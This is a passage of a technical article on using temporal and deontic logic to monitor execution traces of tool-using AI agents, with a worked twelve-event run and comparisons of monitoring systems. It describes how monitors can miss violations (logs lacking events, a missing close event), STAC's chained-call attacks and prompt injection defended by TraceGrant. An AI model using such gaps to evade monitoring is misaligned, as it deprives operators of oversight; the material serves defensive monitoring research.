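# Temporal and deontic logics for monitoring the full execution traces of long-running AI agents

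## Agent traces and the temporal operators that describe them

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating what must hold across a sequence of events, for instance that no payment comes before its approval. Deontic logic is the formal study of what someone must do, must not do and may do. Amir Pnueli brought temporal logic into computer science in 1977 to specify how programs behave over time, and engineers have since built tools that check temporal rules against the logs of working systems. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) describes a check on Google logs that held more than 26 billion events from two years.

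AI agents are a recent addition to the systems that monitoring software can check. An agent here is a large language model (LLM) with access to tools. The model reads a request, picks a tool such as a payment service or a customer database, fills in the arguments, reads the result and picks again, sometimes for days. Policies for agents tend to need both deontic and temporal logic. For example, "Notify the data officer within an hour of an export" contains a duty and a time limit, and a program that checks the rule has to handle both.

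### The record of a run

An event is one recorded step of a run, such as a tool call with its arguments, a result or a human approval. The trace is the ordered record of all events in the run, and a prefix is the part of the trace that exists so far.

Papers differ slightly on what counts as an event. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026), the trace includes user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results, but not the model's internal reasoning. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) stores each step as the tool's name, the arguments, the result and the step's position in the run. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives a position only to the agent's own actions and writes each tool result into the record of the call that produced it. The result field is empty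 until the tool returns, so a check that runs before the call can use only the arguments and the earlier history.

The choice of event types limits which rules a monitor can check. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) gives the example of a log that records only the reading and sending of email, with a rule about which addresses may get a reply. An agent that reads a message, leaks a password and then replies to a permitted address satisfies the rule. No formula over this log can detect the leak, because the log has no event for it.

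Monitoring a long-running agent also requires deciding where its trace begins. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that carry state from one session into the next, including open commitments, permissions, credentials and audit records. In one of its examples, a cached credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to lapse. A trace that starts at the latest prompt would lack the event that explains this access.

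Most guardrails for agents check much less than this. According to Kekatos and colleagues, the typical guardrail inspects the pending call and blocks, for example, a transfer above some amount or any tool not on an approved list. Some guardrails also keep a flag or a counter from earlier in the session, and with enough custom code they can cover a short history. But each rule of that type has to be programmed separately and is hard to audit or reuse.

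Harm often depends on how calls relate to each other. A refund within the permitted amount can still be wrong because nobody approved it, and any approval would have come several events earlier. One recorded chain in STAC, a public collection of 483 attacks on agents, has four calls: search a database, read an entry, confirm the deletion, and delete. Without the third call, the fourth would be identical, but nobody would have confirmed the deletion. STAC's attacks combine calls that look harmless individually, and Kekatos and colleagues quote a success rate above 90 per cent for them.

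OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), a post about a model trained for long tasks, concludes that "monitoring individual actions no longer suffices" for runs of hours, days or weeks. The post is evidence that whole sequences of actions need to be checked, but it doesn't endorse temporal logic in particular. OpenAI wants its monitor to track what the agent is working towards, and a formula over events can only track the events.

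A monitor is a program outside the agent that reads the trace and reports whether a rule holds. A verdict is the monitor's result for one rule on one prefix. *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective* (Basin, Krstić and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes online monitors, which receive events one at a time while the system runs and so have only a prefix, from offline monitors, which receive the finished log and can read it in any order. An online monitor can also check a finished log if the log is replayed as a stream.

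Runtime verification means monitoring a program's execution to check it against a rule. A proof about a program covers every possible run, whereas a monitor covers only the run it observes, and this narrower scope makes monitoring usable on an LLM. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) treats the model as an opaque component. Nobody can verify its internal reasoning, but a monitor can still check its observable behaviour.

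### The operators, on three events

A temporal formula is true or false at a position in a trace. Take a trace of three events:

1. 10:00, export record 4
2. 10:20, notify the data officer about record 4
3. 11:30, close the ticket

The plain statement `export` is true at position 1 and false at positions 2 and 3. A temporal operator builds a new statement from a plain one by referring to other positions. Most of the letters in the table follow *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015), a work on checking business processes against rules. The sign `¬` means "not", `→` means "if … then", and φ and ψ stand for any formulas.

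| Operator | Notation | True at a position when | On the three events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | `G φ` | φ holds there and at every later position | `G ¬pay` is true at 1, since no payment occurs |
| Eventually | `F φ` | φ holds there or at some later position | `F notify` is true at 1 and 2, false at 3 |
| Next | `X φ` | a next position exists and φ holds at it | `X notify` is true at 1 only |
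| Until | `φ U ψ` | ψ holds there or later, and φ holds at every position before that | `¬close U notify` is true at 1 and 2, false at 3 |
| Previous | `Y φ` | a previous position exists and φ holds at it | `Y export` is true at 2 only |
| Once | `O φ` | φ holds there or at some earlier position | `O notify` is false at 1, true at 2 and 3 |
| Since | `φ S ψ` | ψ holds there or earlier, and φ holds at every position after that, up to the current one | `¬close S export` is true at 1 and 2, false at 3 |
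| Time window | `O{≤60 min} φ`, `F{≤60 min} φ` | the operator's condition holds within the stated time | `O{≤60 min} export` is true at 1 and 2, false at 3, when the export is 90 minutes old |
| For every | `∀r φ` | φ holds for every value of r | `∀r (export(r) → F notify(r))` is true at 1, since the notification is about the exported record |

Next, previous, until and since are the basic operators, and the other untimed operators are shorthand for formulas built from them. `F φ` is short for `true U φ`. `G φ`, "always", is short for `¬F ¬φ`, meaning that there is no later point at which φ fails. For the past, `O φ` is short for `true S φ`, and `H φ`, "historically", means that φ has held at every position up to now.

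The since operator, `S`, is the easiest to misread. *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) defines `φ S ψ` to hold at position i when ψ holds at some position j, no later than i, and φ holds at every position from j + 1 to i. So `¬close S export` becomes true at an export and stays true until the ticket closes. The syntax table of *Maris* (2025), a system that enforces privacy policies on groups of agents, reverses the roles, glossing `φ since ψ` as ψ having held since φ was true. Maris evaluates its formulas with MonPoly, which follows the 2008 definition, so an auditor who relied on the gloss would read such a rule backwards.

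The until formula `φ U ψ` is false if ψ never happens, but someone who says "keep the door locked until the guard arrives" isn't promising that the guard will arrive. For this everyday sense, logicians use weak until, `(φ U ψ) ∨ G φ`, where `∨` means "or". It is true if ψ happens and φ holds up to that point, or if φ always holds.

The meaning of "next" depends on what has a position in the log. In the numbering of Xiao and colleagues, the next position is the agent's next action. If tool results have their own lines in the log, the next event after a call may be only its result. Linear temporal logic (LTL), the standard logic with these operators, is defined over traces that never end, so every position has a next one. Its variant LTLf is defined over traces that do end, as every agent's run eventually does. In LTLf, the last event has no next position, so `X φ` is false there for every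 φ. *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)* (2026) therefore lists both the ordinary next and a weak next, which is true at the last event.

Time windows are measured from the time stamp of the current event. *Maris* uses one to require a database query within the last 3,600 seconds before an agent sends outreach messages to patients. Basin and colleagues' definition assumes that time stamps never decrease and always eventually increase. Two positions may share a time stamp. In MonPoly's log format, events at different positions are ordered even if their time stamps are equal, but events at the same position are not. This affects rules that require prior approval when the approval and payment occur in the same second. A window that starts at zero includes the current position, so `O approve` accepts an approval at the same position as the payment.

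"For every" ties a rule to particular objects. Without it, `G (export → F notify)` accepts a run that exports records 4 and 5 and then sends one notification, about record 4. `G ∀r (export(r) → F notify(r))` requires a notification about each exported record. Elkoussy and Perez check such a formula by collecting the values that occur in the trace, substituting each for the variable and testing the resulting formulas one by one. *Early Verification of Legal Compliance via Bounded Satisfiability Checking* (2022) allows "for every" only with a guard, in the form "for every r, if this event about r occurs, then …", so that the checker doesn't have to search through every conceivable record number.

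*SoK* (2026), a review of temporal reasoning in intrusion detection, summarizes how the common logics differ: LTL covers order, metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time intervals, and metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds "for every" and "there is" over the data in events.

### Duties, and violations that a prefix can show

Under the rules in force, an obligation is something the agent must do, a prohibition is something it must not do, and a permission is something it may do.

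Temporal operators supply the timing for all three, and a temporal formula is enough for many rules. It is not enough when a rule says what should happen after another rule has been broken. For example, after one unapproved payment, the formula for "always, no payment without approval" is false for the whole run, whatever the agent does later, and it doesn't specify what the agent must do next. Deontic logic has a vocabulary for such follow-up duties.

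Rules also differ in whether a monitor can catch a violation before the run ends. A safety property is a rule whose every violation is visible in some finite prefix of the trace. One example is "no deletion without an earlier approval." Once an unapproved deletion occurs, nothing later in the run can undo the violation. Basin and colleagues call the trace up to that point a bad prefix.

A liveness property is a rule that no finite prefix of a trace can violate, because the required event may still occur. Elkoussy and Perez give the example that every search must eventually lead to a citation, `G (search → F cite)`. Their system checks such rules only after the trace is finished.

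Adding "within 60 minutes" makes the citation rule a safety property, because once an hour has passed after a search without a citation, no later event can undo the violation. In their 2008 paper, Basin and colleagues state more generally that putting "always" in front of a formula yields a safety property if every future operator in the formula has a finite window, though some safety properties of MFOTL do not have this form. This depends on the assumption that time keeps advancing. If the log contains no events after the search, a monitor that reads only events cannot tell that the hour has passed.

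### One run and five rules

Consider an agent that works on a customer's ticket for just over a day, with access to customer records and a payment service. Its operator has set five rules.

- **R1.** No payment above 1,000 euros unless a human approved that payment within the last 24 hours.
- **R2.** After exporting a customer record, notify the data officer about it within 60 minutes.
- **R3.** After a payment without approval, report it within two hours.
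- **R4.** The agent may read customer records only while the ticket is open.
- **R5.** From the first export until the ticket closes, audit logging stays on.

The run produces twelve events. Times are in hours and minutes from the start, so 26:00 is two hours into the second day. Audit logging is on throughout.

| Position | Time | Event | As a statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00:00 | The ticket opens | `open` |
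| 2 | 00:10 | The agent reads record 7 | `read(7)` |
| 3 | 00:30 | A human approves payment A, 1,800 euros | `approve(A, 1800)` |
| 4 | 02:00 | The agent pays A | `pay(A, 1800)` |
| 5 | 03:00 | The agent exports record 7 | `export(7)` |
| 6 | 03:40 | The agent notifies the data officer about record 7 | `notify(7)` |
| 7 | 05:00 | The agent exports record 9 | `export(9)` |
| 8 | 06:30 | The agent notifies the data officer about record 9 | `notify(9)` |
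| 9 | 26:00 | The agent pays B, 2,400 euros, without approval | `pay(B, 2400)` |
| 10 | 27:15 | The agent reports payment B | `report(B)` |
| 11 | 28:00 | The ticket closes | `close` |
| 12 | 28:05 | The agent reads record 7 | `read(7)` |

Positions 2 and 12 hold the same call with the same argument, so a checker that receives one call at a time cannot tell them apart. The two payments differ in name and amount, but R1 depends on whether position 3 or anything like it came before, and neither call contains that information.

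R1 is a prohibition with an exception. As a formula:

`G ∀p ∀a (pay(p, a) ∧ a > 1000 → O{≤24 h} approve(p, a))`

The formula means that at every position, for every payment p and amount a, if the agent pays p and a is above 1,000 euros, then a human approved p for the amount a at some point in the last 24 hours. The sign `∧` means "and". The formula repeats both p and a to express "that payment" because, with p alone, an approval for 1,800 euros would also cover a payment of 18,000 euros under the same name. The sign `>` translates "above", so a payment of exactly 1,000 euros needs no approval.

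Rules of this form are common for agents. Kekatos and colleagues write "a destructive action needs an earlier approval" as `G ∀a (destructive(a) → O approved(a))`, which is R1 without the amount and the window. The agent rules that Barke and Murali assign to LTL include a ban on deleting a resource the agent did not own earlier in the session, a requirement to authenticate a customer before retrieving their order, and a ban on using a capability after its revocation. All of these rules refer to earlier events. *MENTOR* (2026), a system that sits between an agent and its tools, also uses LTL for the order of tool calls and for duties the agent must fulfill before it declares itself done.

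R2 is an obligation, and its formula looks forward:

`G ∀r (export(r) → F{≤60 min} notify(r))`

At every position, for every record r, if the agent exports r, then it notifies the data officer about r at some point in the next 60 minutes, up to and including the 60-minute mark. The 2008 paper gives a programming example with the same pattern, in which the variable `out` must store x within 5 time units whenever the variable `in` stores an input x.

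Whether a rule's time window covers the past or the future determines when a monitor can judge the rule. The monitor can judge R1 as soon as the agent makes a payment, because the prefix already contains everything relevant, but it may have to wait up to an hour after an export to judge R2. A single rule can also combine past and future windows. *Policy Monitoring in First-Order Temporal Logic* (Basin, Klaedtke and Müller, 2010) gives an example from financial reporting: if a customer was involved in a suspicious transaction within the last 30 days, the bank must report each of that customer's new transactions as suspicious within two days.

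R3 has a forward window like R2, but it applies only after a payment without approval. For any sum above 1,000 euros, such a payment breaches R1. R4 grants a permission that lasts while the ticket is open. The log has no event for this condition, but the since operator derives it from the open and close events. The ticket is open at a position if `¬close S open` holds there. R5 is an obligation to keep something true over a period. No pair of events in this run marks where logging starts or stops, so the log has to record whether logging is on at each of the twelve positions.

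## Obligations and prohibitions with deadlines

The example run doesn't satisfy the formula for R2, `G ∀r (export(r) → F{≤60 min} notify(r))`, because the notice about record 9 came late. But the formula has no symbol for duty, and an auditor may also want to know whether the agent owes a notification at 05:30 and whether it still owes one at 06:15. Answering that requires a deontic operator as well as a temporal one.

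### Ideal worlds and a violation marker

Standard deontic logic adds an operator for "it is obligatory that". Logicians usually write it as O, but `O` already stands for "once", so the formulas below use `Ob`. An act φ is forbidden if its absence is obligatory (`Ob ¬φ`) and permitted if its absence is not obligatory (`¬Ob ¬φ`).

`Ob φ` is true if φ is true in every ideal world. A possible world is a complete alternative course of events, and it is ideal if everybody in it does what they ought to do. Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026), in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, use this definition for legal contracts, though they speak of "deontically accessible" situations and drop an older scheme that ranked situations by how ideal they were. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, tie the ideal worlds to actions. At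 each moment, at least one of the actions open to an agent is allowed, and the agent ought to bring about φ if φ is true whichever allowed action it takes. An agent therefore cannot have a duty to do something and a duty not to do it at the same moment. Written policies sometimes contain such conflicts, which standard deontic logic treats as contradictions.

The actual world need not be one of the ideal ones, so `Ob notify` can be true even if the agent violates the obligation by notifying nobody. But a monitor reads only the log of the actual run, so it has no ideal worlds to compare that run with.

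Another difficulty is that anything that follows logically from an obligatory statement is also obligatory. If the agent ought to notify the data officer, then it ought to notify the data officer or delete the record, since it does one or the other in every world where it notifies the officer. Logicians call this Ross's paradox. An agent that deletes the record without notifying the officer satisfies the derived duty but not the original one, so a monitor should check only the duties that the operator wrote down.

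The logician Alan Ross Anderson expressed obligation without a special operator, using a statement V that means "there is a violation". He defined `Ob φ` as `□(¬φ → V)`, where `□` means "necessarily", so φ is obligatory if its absence necessarily implies a violation. He also required that V be avoidable, which corresponds to Rong and Ding's condition that some action is always allowed.

The reduction gives a monitor a marker to look for. For R2, it becomes:

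`G ∀r ((export(r) ∧ ¬F{≤60 min} notify(r)) → V)`

At position 7 the agent exports record 9, and no notification follows by 06:00, so V is true there. No tool writes V into the log, so the monitor has to derive it from the rule. A single V would not distinguish violations of R1 from violations of R2, so a practical monitor needs a separate marker for each rule and object, such as `V2(9)`. Rong and Ding mention earlier work by Lorini that expresses temporal obligations similarly, with variables that stand for violations.

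In the formula, a missing notification implies V, but V could be true for some other reason. To infer a missing notification from the marker, an auditor needs a definition that makes `V2(9)` true exactly when the agent has failed to notify in time.

### Where "eventually" goes

`Ob F notify` means that the agent has a duty now to notify, which it may perform at any later point. `F Ob notify` means that the agent will at some later point have a duty to notify, though it may have none now.

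R2 has the first form, with a time limit. The duty begins as soon as the agent exports record 7 at 03:00, and the agent has until 04:00 to perform it. If the operator had instead required a notification at the moment the ticket closes, `F Ob notify` would be true at 03:00, because the ticket closes at 28:00, but the agent would owe nothing yet. If the operator stopped the run at 03:30, an auditor would find an open duty under R2 and none under the alternative rule. Neither formula follows from the other in Rong and Ding's logic, which has no principles linking duty to time.

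In one formalization, `F Ob` represents a promise to do something in the future without a fixed date. This means that someone who has made a promise isn't bound yet but will be at some point. `Ob F` seems better for an agent's commitments because the obligation starts when the agent makes the promise, so a monitor can open a record then.

Their other example is a borrower who must pay interest every year until repaying the principal. In the notation used here, this is `(Ob interest) U repay`, a duty that holds at every position before repayment. Ordinary until is true only if repayment eventually happens, so the formula is false for a borrower who never repays. Weak until would keep the duty in force in that case.

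Leaving out "eventually" also changes the rule. In Kalala and colleagues' example, unlocking a door creates a duty to lock it again. They explain that the agent must lock the door in some later situation, but their formula makes "the door is locked" obligatory in the situation directly after the unlocking. A monitor that followed the formula would report a violation as soon as the door was unlocked.

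### Achieving something and maintaining something

R2 is an achievement obligation, a duty to bring something about at least once, usually before a deadline:

`G ∀r (export(r) → Ob F{≤60 min} notify(r))`

R5 is a maintenance obligation, a duty to keep something true throughout a period. With `log` for "audit logging is on", `export` for the export of any record, and `W` for weak until, it reads:

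`G (export → Ob (log W close))`

To check the run itself, the monitor drops `Ob` and tests `G (export → (log W close))`. If each position holds only one event, the same rule can be written with a past operator as `G ((¬close S export) → log)`. In the example run, the duty is in force from position 5 to position 10. The ticket closes at position 11, so the agent could switch logging off at that event without breaking the rule. To cover the closing event as well, the rule has to use `log W (close ∧ log)`.

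A single event can fulfil an achievement obligation. The notification at 03:40 discharges the duty about record 7, and no later event can change that. A maintenance obligation is violated by any lapse, even a brief one. If logging were off at position 9, switching it back on at position 10 would not repair the violation. The agent also can't discharge R5 early, because it has to keep logging switched on until the ticket closes.

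Deadlines have opposite effects on obligations and prohibitions. *Runtime Verification of Contracts with Themulus*, by Aranda García, Cambronero and colleagues, presents a tool for monitoring timed contracts between several parties. In one contract, based on the rules of Madrid's airport, a passenger at the check-in desk must present a boarding pass within five minutes. Each obligation or prohibition in Themulus includes its remaining time. The required action satisfies an obligation and other actions leave it in place, but if the time reaches zero, the obligation is violated. The forbidden action violates a prohibition, which is satisfied if the time reaches zero first.

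Under R2, the duty about record 7 has 20 minutes left when the agent notifies the data officer, and the duty about record 9 runs out at 06:00. In Themulus, an action at exactly the 60-minute mark is too late, because an obligation with no time left already counts as violated. The formula `F{≤60 min} notify(r)` accepts a notification at that mark, so anyone translating a policy between the two notations has to check this boundary.

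### Obligations as liveness properties

Older work often gave obligations no deadline. In *Event Systems and Access Control*, Méry and Merz ask what it means for an information system to implement an obligation. They reject treating an obligation to do one thing as a ban on doing anything else until it is done, because this would stop a user who has to change a password from logging in to do so.

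They propose instead to read obligations as liveness properties, in a strict and a weak version. Here `obl` is the condition that creates the duty and `e` is the required event. The strict version, `G (obl → F e)`, requires the event to occur eventually whenever the duty arises. The weak version, `G (obl → F (e ∨ ¬obl))`, also lets the duty end if its condition stops being true. In their example, a client has to pay instalments on a loan while money is due. If the client pays off the whole loan with one extra payment, no instalment follows, and only the weak version treats this as compliant.

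The liveness reading of obligations suits Méry and Merz because they want to prove properties of a model of the whole system, and a proof can cover runs that never end. A monitor has only a finite prefix of a run, and no finite prefix can violate a liveness property. Méry and Merz remark that a real-time deadline, such as the end of the month for a payment, would be more natural in some applications, but they don't develop the idea.

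Adding a deadline turns the obligation into a safety property, as the 60-minute limit does for R2. The deadline can also be an event. "Notify the data officer before the ticket closes" becomes:

`G ∀r (export(r) → (¬close W notify(r)))`

This is also a safety property, since a closing event without an earlier notification completes a bad prefix. But if the ticket never closes, the agent can comply without ever sending the notification. An operator who wants the notification sent regardless needs a clock deadline or a second rule that the ticket must close.

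### What happens at the deadline

Broersen, Dignum, Dignum and Meyer built the deadline into the obligation operator itself in *Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines* (2004). Their operator takes two conditions: ρ, which the agent must achieve, and δ, which marks the deadline. It combines temporal logic with Anderson's violation marker. On a single trace, the obligation to achieve ρ by δ amounts to:

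`¬(¬ρ U (δ ∧ ¬ρ ∧ ¬V))`

The formula requires nothing before the deadline. If the agent has not achieved ρ by the deadline, V must be true at that point, marking a violation.

This formula is also true if ρ happens before δ even if no one has imposed a duty. It specifies when a violation occurs but not whether a duty exists, so a monitor that must list open duties needs a separate record of them.

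The log has no event at 06:00, the deadline for record 9. If δ means "at least 60 minutes have passed since the export", it first becomes true at position 8, at 06:30, when the agent also notifies the data officer. Because ρ and δ are true at the same position, the formula requires no violation, although the notification is half an hour late. The time window in R2 avoids this mistake, because `F{≤60 min} notify(9)` compares time stamps and is false at position 7. Inserting a clock event into the trace at 06:00 also works. Aranda García and colleagues set timers for a related reason, since a monitor that waits for the next event may report a missed deadline too late.

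The notification at 06:30 discharges the duty only if the duty is persistent, meaning that it stays in force until the agent performs it. In that case, the agent still owes the notification at 06:15 and discharges the duty late. A non-persistent obligation ends at its deadline, so the agent owes nothing at 06:15 and the later notification discharges nothing. The agent violates its duty at 06:00 in both cases.

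R2 is violated on both readings, and it is unclear from its wording which one the operator meant. Persistence probably fits the rule's purpose better, because a data officer needs to know about an export even if the news comes late. A meeting reminder would be different, since it is useless once the meeting is over.

A monitor can handle the persistent reading by checking both R2's formula and `G ∀r (export(r) → F notify(r))`, which has no deadline. The example run violates R2's formula but satisfies the one without a deadline. The run would have violated both if the agent had never sent the notification about record 9. The formula without a deadline is a liveness property, so the monitor can't report a breach of it before the run ends.

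In Kalala and colleagues' system, an obligation continues from one situation to the next unless something explicitly stops it. Rong and Ding leave the question of persistence open, but they cite Broersen and Brunel's 2008 paper on how obligations propagate through time, *'What I Fail to Do Today, I Have to Do Tomorrow'*. R3's duty to report a payment differs from a persisting obligation because it is a new duty that arises only after a violation, rather than the original duty continuing.

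### Keeping a record of open duties

A monitor that tracks duties individually must store each one's state. In *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star*, Akaichi, Flouris and colleagues (2025) give every obligation a start time and a deadline, and use recorded events to determine whether it is, for example, active, fulfilled, violated or expired. In their hospital example, a patient must sign a form before the scheduled end of her stay, and her doctor must sign the diagnostic report within 12 hours of her actual discharge. The hospital knows the patient's deadline in advance, but can calculate the doctor's only after the patient has left. R2 resembles the doctor's duty because its deadline depends on when the agent exports a record.

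An export triggers a duty under R2, which stays pending until the agent discharges it or the hour runs out. The agent discharges the duty for record 7 after 40 minutes but does not discharge the one for record 9 within the hour. The operator could also have waived the duty. If, for instance, the data officer had said at 05:30 that no notice about record 9 was necessary, the monitor would need an event for this waiver, or it would still report a violation at 06:00.

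Two systems from 2026 keep such records for AI agents. *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is designed mainly to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads. Before the agent starts, TraceGrant translates the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted effects, the obligations, the evidence that may supply missing details and the conditions for completion. An Obligation Ledger then records each obligation as PENDING, ACTIVE, VERIFIED or WAIVED.

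Suppose a user asks the agent to find out who owns a project and send that person a report. Sending the report stays PENDING until the agent has looked up the owner, and then becomes ACTIVE. It becomes VERIFIED once TraceGrant confirms that the tool and arguments match what it authorised, the call succeeded, the required result is observable and the evidence behind the arguments is still valid. A success message from the email tool is not enough. An obligation is WAIVED if an exemption written into the contract applies. TraceGrant accepts the agent's claim to have finished only when every hard obligation is VERIFIED or WAIVED.

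The Ledger has no state for a violated obligation, which makes sense for the steps of a task because a step the agent hasn't done yet just leaves the task unfinished. The Ledger stores evidence, obligation states, remaining call budgets and authorisation certificates, but no deadlines. If R2's notifications were obligations in this Ledger, the one at 06:30 would become VERIFIED just like the one at 03:40. Liao and colleagues report no successful attacks in 949 test cases on one benchmark and 400 on another, but these results measure resistance to prompt injection, not how well the Ledger would track an operator's standing duties.

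*Beyond Corrected Memory* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for judging whether agents that share a memory have met their obligations, including those with deadlines. In the main example, a procurement agent learns that an approval has been revoked, places the order anyway, and then has to cancel it by a checkpoint. The record of an obligation includes who is responsible, who else may resolve it, what activates it, its deadline, the accepted ways of discharging it and any exceptions. The obligation can be absent, pending, uncertain, active_due or discharged.

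The framework treats "violated" as a verdict, not a state. It reaches this verdict only if a problem has been established, the duty is still binding at its deadline, the record covers every place where a response could have occurred, and there was no acceptable response. If gaps in the record leave the matter unresolved, the verdict is "undetermined". The framework records a cancellation after the deadline as recovery rather than timely fulfilment, and the violation stands.

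| Stage of an R2 duty | In the example run | TraceGrant | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force, with time left | Record 9 from 05:00 to 06:00 | ACTIVE | pending |
| Performed in time | Record 7 at 03:40 | VERIFIED | discharged |
| Deadline missed | Record 9 at 06:00 | Still ACTIVE | active_due; violation if the record is complete |
| Performed late | Record 9 at 06:30 | VERIFIED | Recovery; the violation stands |
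| Excused | Does not occur | WAIVED, if the contract provides for it | Exception, or authorised deferral to a later deadline |

"Pending" means different things in the two systems. In TraceGrant, the agent can't act on a PENDING obligation until earlier steps are done. In Yu and colleagues' system, a duty is pending before its deadline, even while the agent is free to perform it. An auditor who combined the two logs without translating the states would get the wrong list of open duties.

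The systems also differ on whether a discharge is final. In one of Yu and colleagues' test cases, an agent has to restore a server's encryption settings and keep them in place until the deadline. The agent applies the fix on time, but in one version of the run a later rollback undoes it, which revokes the discharge. Such a duty combines achievement with maintenance, so a log that only records the repair isn't enough to judge it. Yu and colleagues tested this on 82 pairs of runs in which one run met its duty and the other violated it. When they removed the evidence that the repair had lasted, the two runs' remaining records were identical in 69 pairs.

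Those pairs came from a controlled test, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. Yu and colleagues also had people annotate 360 natural logs, of which 43 contained violations. In most of those 43, an agent had relied on an unsupported assumption. Acting on a replaced approval, the mistake in the procurement example, was not the main violation in any of them.

### "Approval before deletion" is a prohibition

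A rule such as "get approval before deleting a file" is logically a conditional prohibition of the same form as R1. It forbids the agent to delete a file unless somebody has approved the deletion, so an agent that never deletes anything complies without asking for approval. People often call such a rule an obligation because it is worded as an instruction to get something.

If the operator encodes the rule as a duty to obtain approval, `F approve`, a monitor will report a violation at the end of every run in which the agent had nothing to delete. The formula `G ∀f (delete(f) → F approve(f))` accepts an approval that arrives after the file has been deleted. In a ledger like TraceGrant's, a hard obligation to obtain approval would stay open if the agent decided not to delete the file, and the agent could never finish its task. The agent does have to look up the project owner, however, because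 the user has asked it to send the report.

Méry and Merz express permissions and prohibitions as conditions on whether an event can occur. In their bank example, the system must not grant a new loan if the risk is high. A monitor can test such a condition when the agent proposes a call, and block the call if the test fails, without a timer or a list of open duties. It needs both for R2, because an agent can violate an obligation by doing nothing, which leaves no call to block.

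## Permissions, exceptions and duties that follow a violation

Under R4, the agent may read customer records only while the ticket is open. An agent can violate a prohibition by acting and an obligation by failing to act, but it can't violate a permission. If it never read a record while the ticket was open, it would have left a permission unused and broken no rule. What a monitor can check in R4 comes from the word "only", which forbids reading at any other time:

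`G ∀r (read(r) → (¬close S open))`

The ticket is open at position 2, so the read complies. At position 12 the ticket has been closed for five minutes, so the same call violates R4. The permission is an exception to a general ban on reading, and the monitor has to detect when the exception ends, which here is when the ticket closes. If the ticketing system failed to log the closing event, `¬close S open` would still be true at 28:05 and the monitor would accept the read.

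### Permitted, forbidden or neither

If the operator had written "the agent may read customer records while the ticket is open", without "only", no rule would cover the read at 28:05. Logicians call an action weakly permitted if no rule forbids it, and strongly permitted if some rule explicitly grants it. The read at 28:05 would be only weakly permitted, and the definition `¬Ob ¬φ` expresses only this weak permission.

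The Authorization and Obligation Policy Language (AOPL), which Gelfond and Lobo designed in 2008, distinguishes the two senses. In *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, Tummala and Inclezan (2025) use it to classify a single action as strongly compliant if the rules imply a permission for it, non-compliant if they imply a prohibition, and underspecified if they imply neither. Without "only", the late read is underspecified. This label is useful to an auditor because it points to a gap in the policy rather than misconduct by the agent.

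An action fits none of the groups if one rule normally permits it, another normally forbids it, and the policy doesn't rank the two rules. The policy then has two equally good sets of conclusions, one with the permission and one with the prohibition. Tummala and Inclezan regard such a policy as badly designed and limit their method to policies without this ambiguity.

A monitor that must accept or reject every call needs a default for actions that the rules neither permit nor forbid. If R4 omitted "only", the monitor would still reject the read at 28:05 under default denial, because no rule permits it, but would accept it under default permission.

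### Payment B: a violation and its repair

A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that arises because another duty was violated. R3 imposes one on payment B, which lacked the approval that R1 demands. If "without approval" means the same in both rules, R3 reads:

`G ∀p ∀a ((pay(p, a) ∧ ¬O{≤24 h} approve(p, a)) → F{≤2 h} report(p))`

The monitor finds R1 violated at position 9 and R3 satisfied at position 10, when the agent reports the payment after 75 minutes. It may be tempting to merge the two rules into one, "approved, or reported within two hours":

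`G ∀p ∀a ((pay(p, a) ∧ a > 1000) → (O{≤24 h} approve(p, a) ∨ F{≤2 h} report(p)))`

This formula is true of the example run, because a human approved payment A 90 minutes before the agent made it and the agent reported payment B in time. An auditor who received only this verdict would think that both payments were in order. The formula would also be true of an agent that never asked for approval and reported every payment an hour later, and its auditor would be misled in the same way. The merged formula also delays the verdict. R1 is violated at 26:00, but the merged formula is still undecided then, and the report of payment B at 27:15 satisfies it.

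Standard deontic logic has trouble with the same rules because no ideal world contains an unapproved payment. `Ob (unapproved → report)` and `Ob (unapproved → ¬report)` are therefore both true, but only because their condition is never met in an ideal world. The duty to report must depend on what happens in the actual world, as in `unapproved → Ob report`. The formula for R3 does this by referring to the payment in the log.

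### Governatori's Privacy Act

So far temporal logic seems to manage, as long as each rule gets its own formula. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argued that it might still be unsuitable for real norms, because in real law compensated violations interact with permissions. His example is a fictional Privacy Act, modelled on Australian privacy law, with three sections:

1. Collecting personal information is forbidden, unless a court order authorises it.
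2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
3. Collecting medical information is forbidden, unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

The Act defines personal and medical information so that they don't overlap. Suppose an organisation without a court order collects both kinds at the same time, realises its mistake and destroys the personal information unread. Section 2 excuses it for collecting the personal information. But the organisation never had permission to collect personal information, so the exception in section 3 doesn't apply and collecting the medical information was illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and all agreed with this result. He calls this a "pseudo empirical validation".

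Let A stand for collecting personal information. Governatori treats a prohibition as a maintenance obligation, so "A is forbidden" becomes `G ¬A`, "A never happens". Deontic logic usually defines permission as the absence of a prohibition, so "A is permitted" becomes `¬G ¬A`, which is equivalent to `F A`, "A will happen at some point".

If there is a court order, the ban `G ¬A` contradicts the permission `F A`. Governatori solves this by writing the exception into the ban, which then applies only if there is no court order (C is false). A second problem is that, under the natural translation of section 2, the duty to compensate never arises. The translation begins "if A is forbidden and A happens", or `G ¬A ∧ A`, which can never be true because `G` ("always") includes the present.

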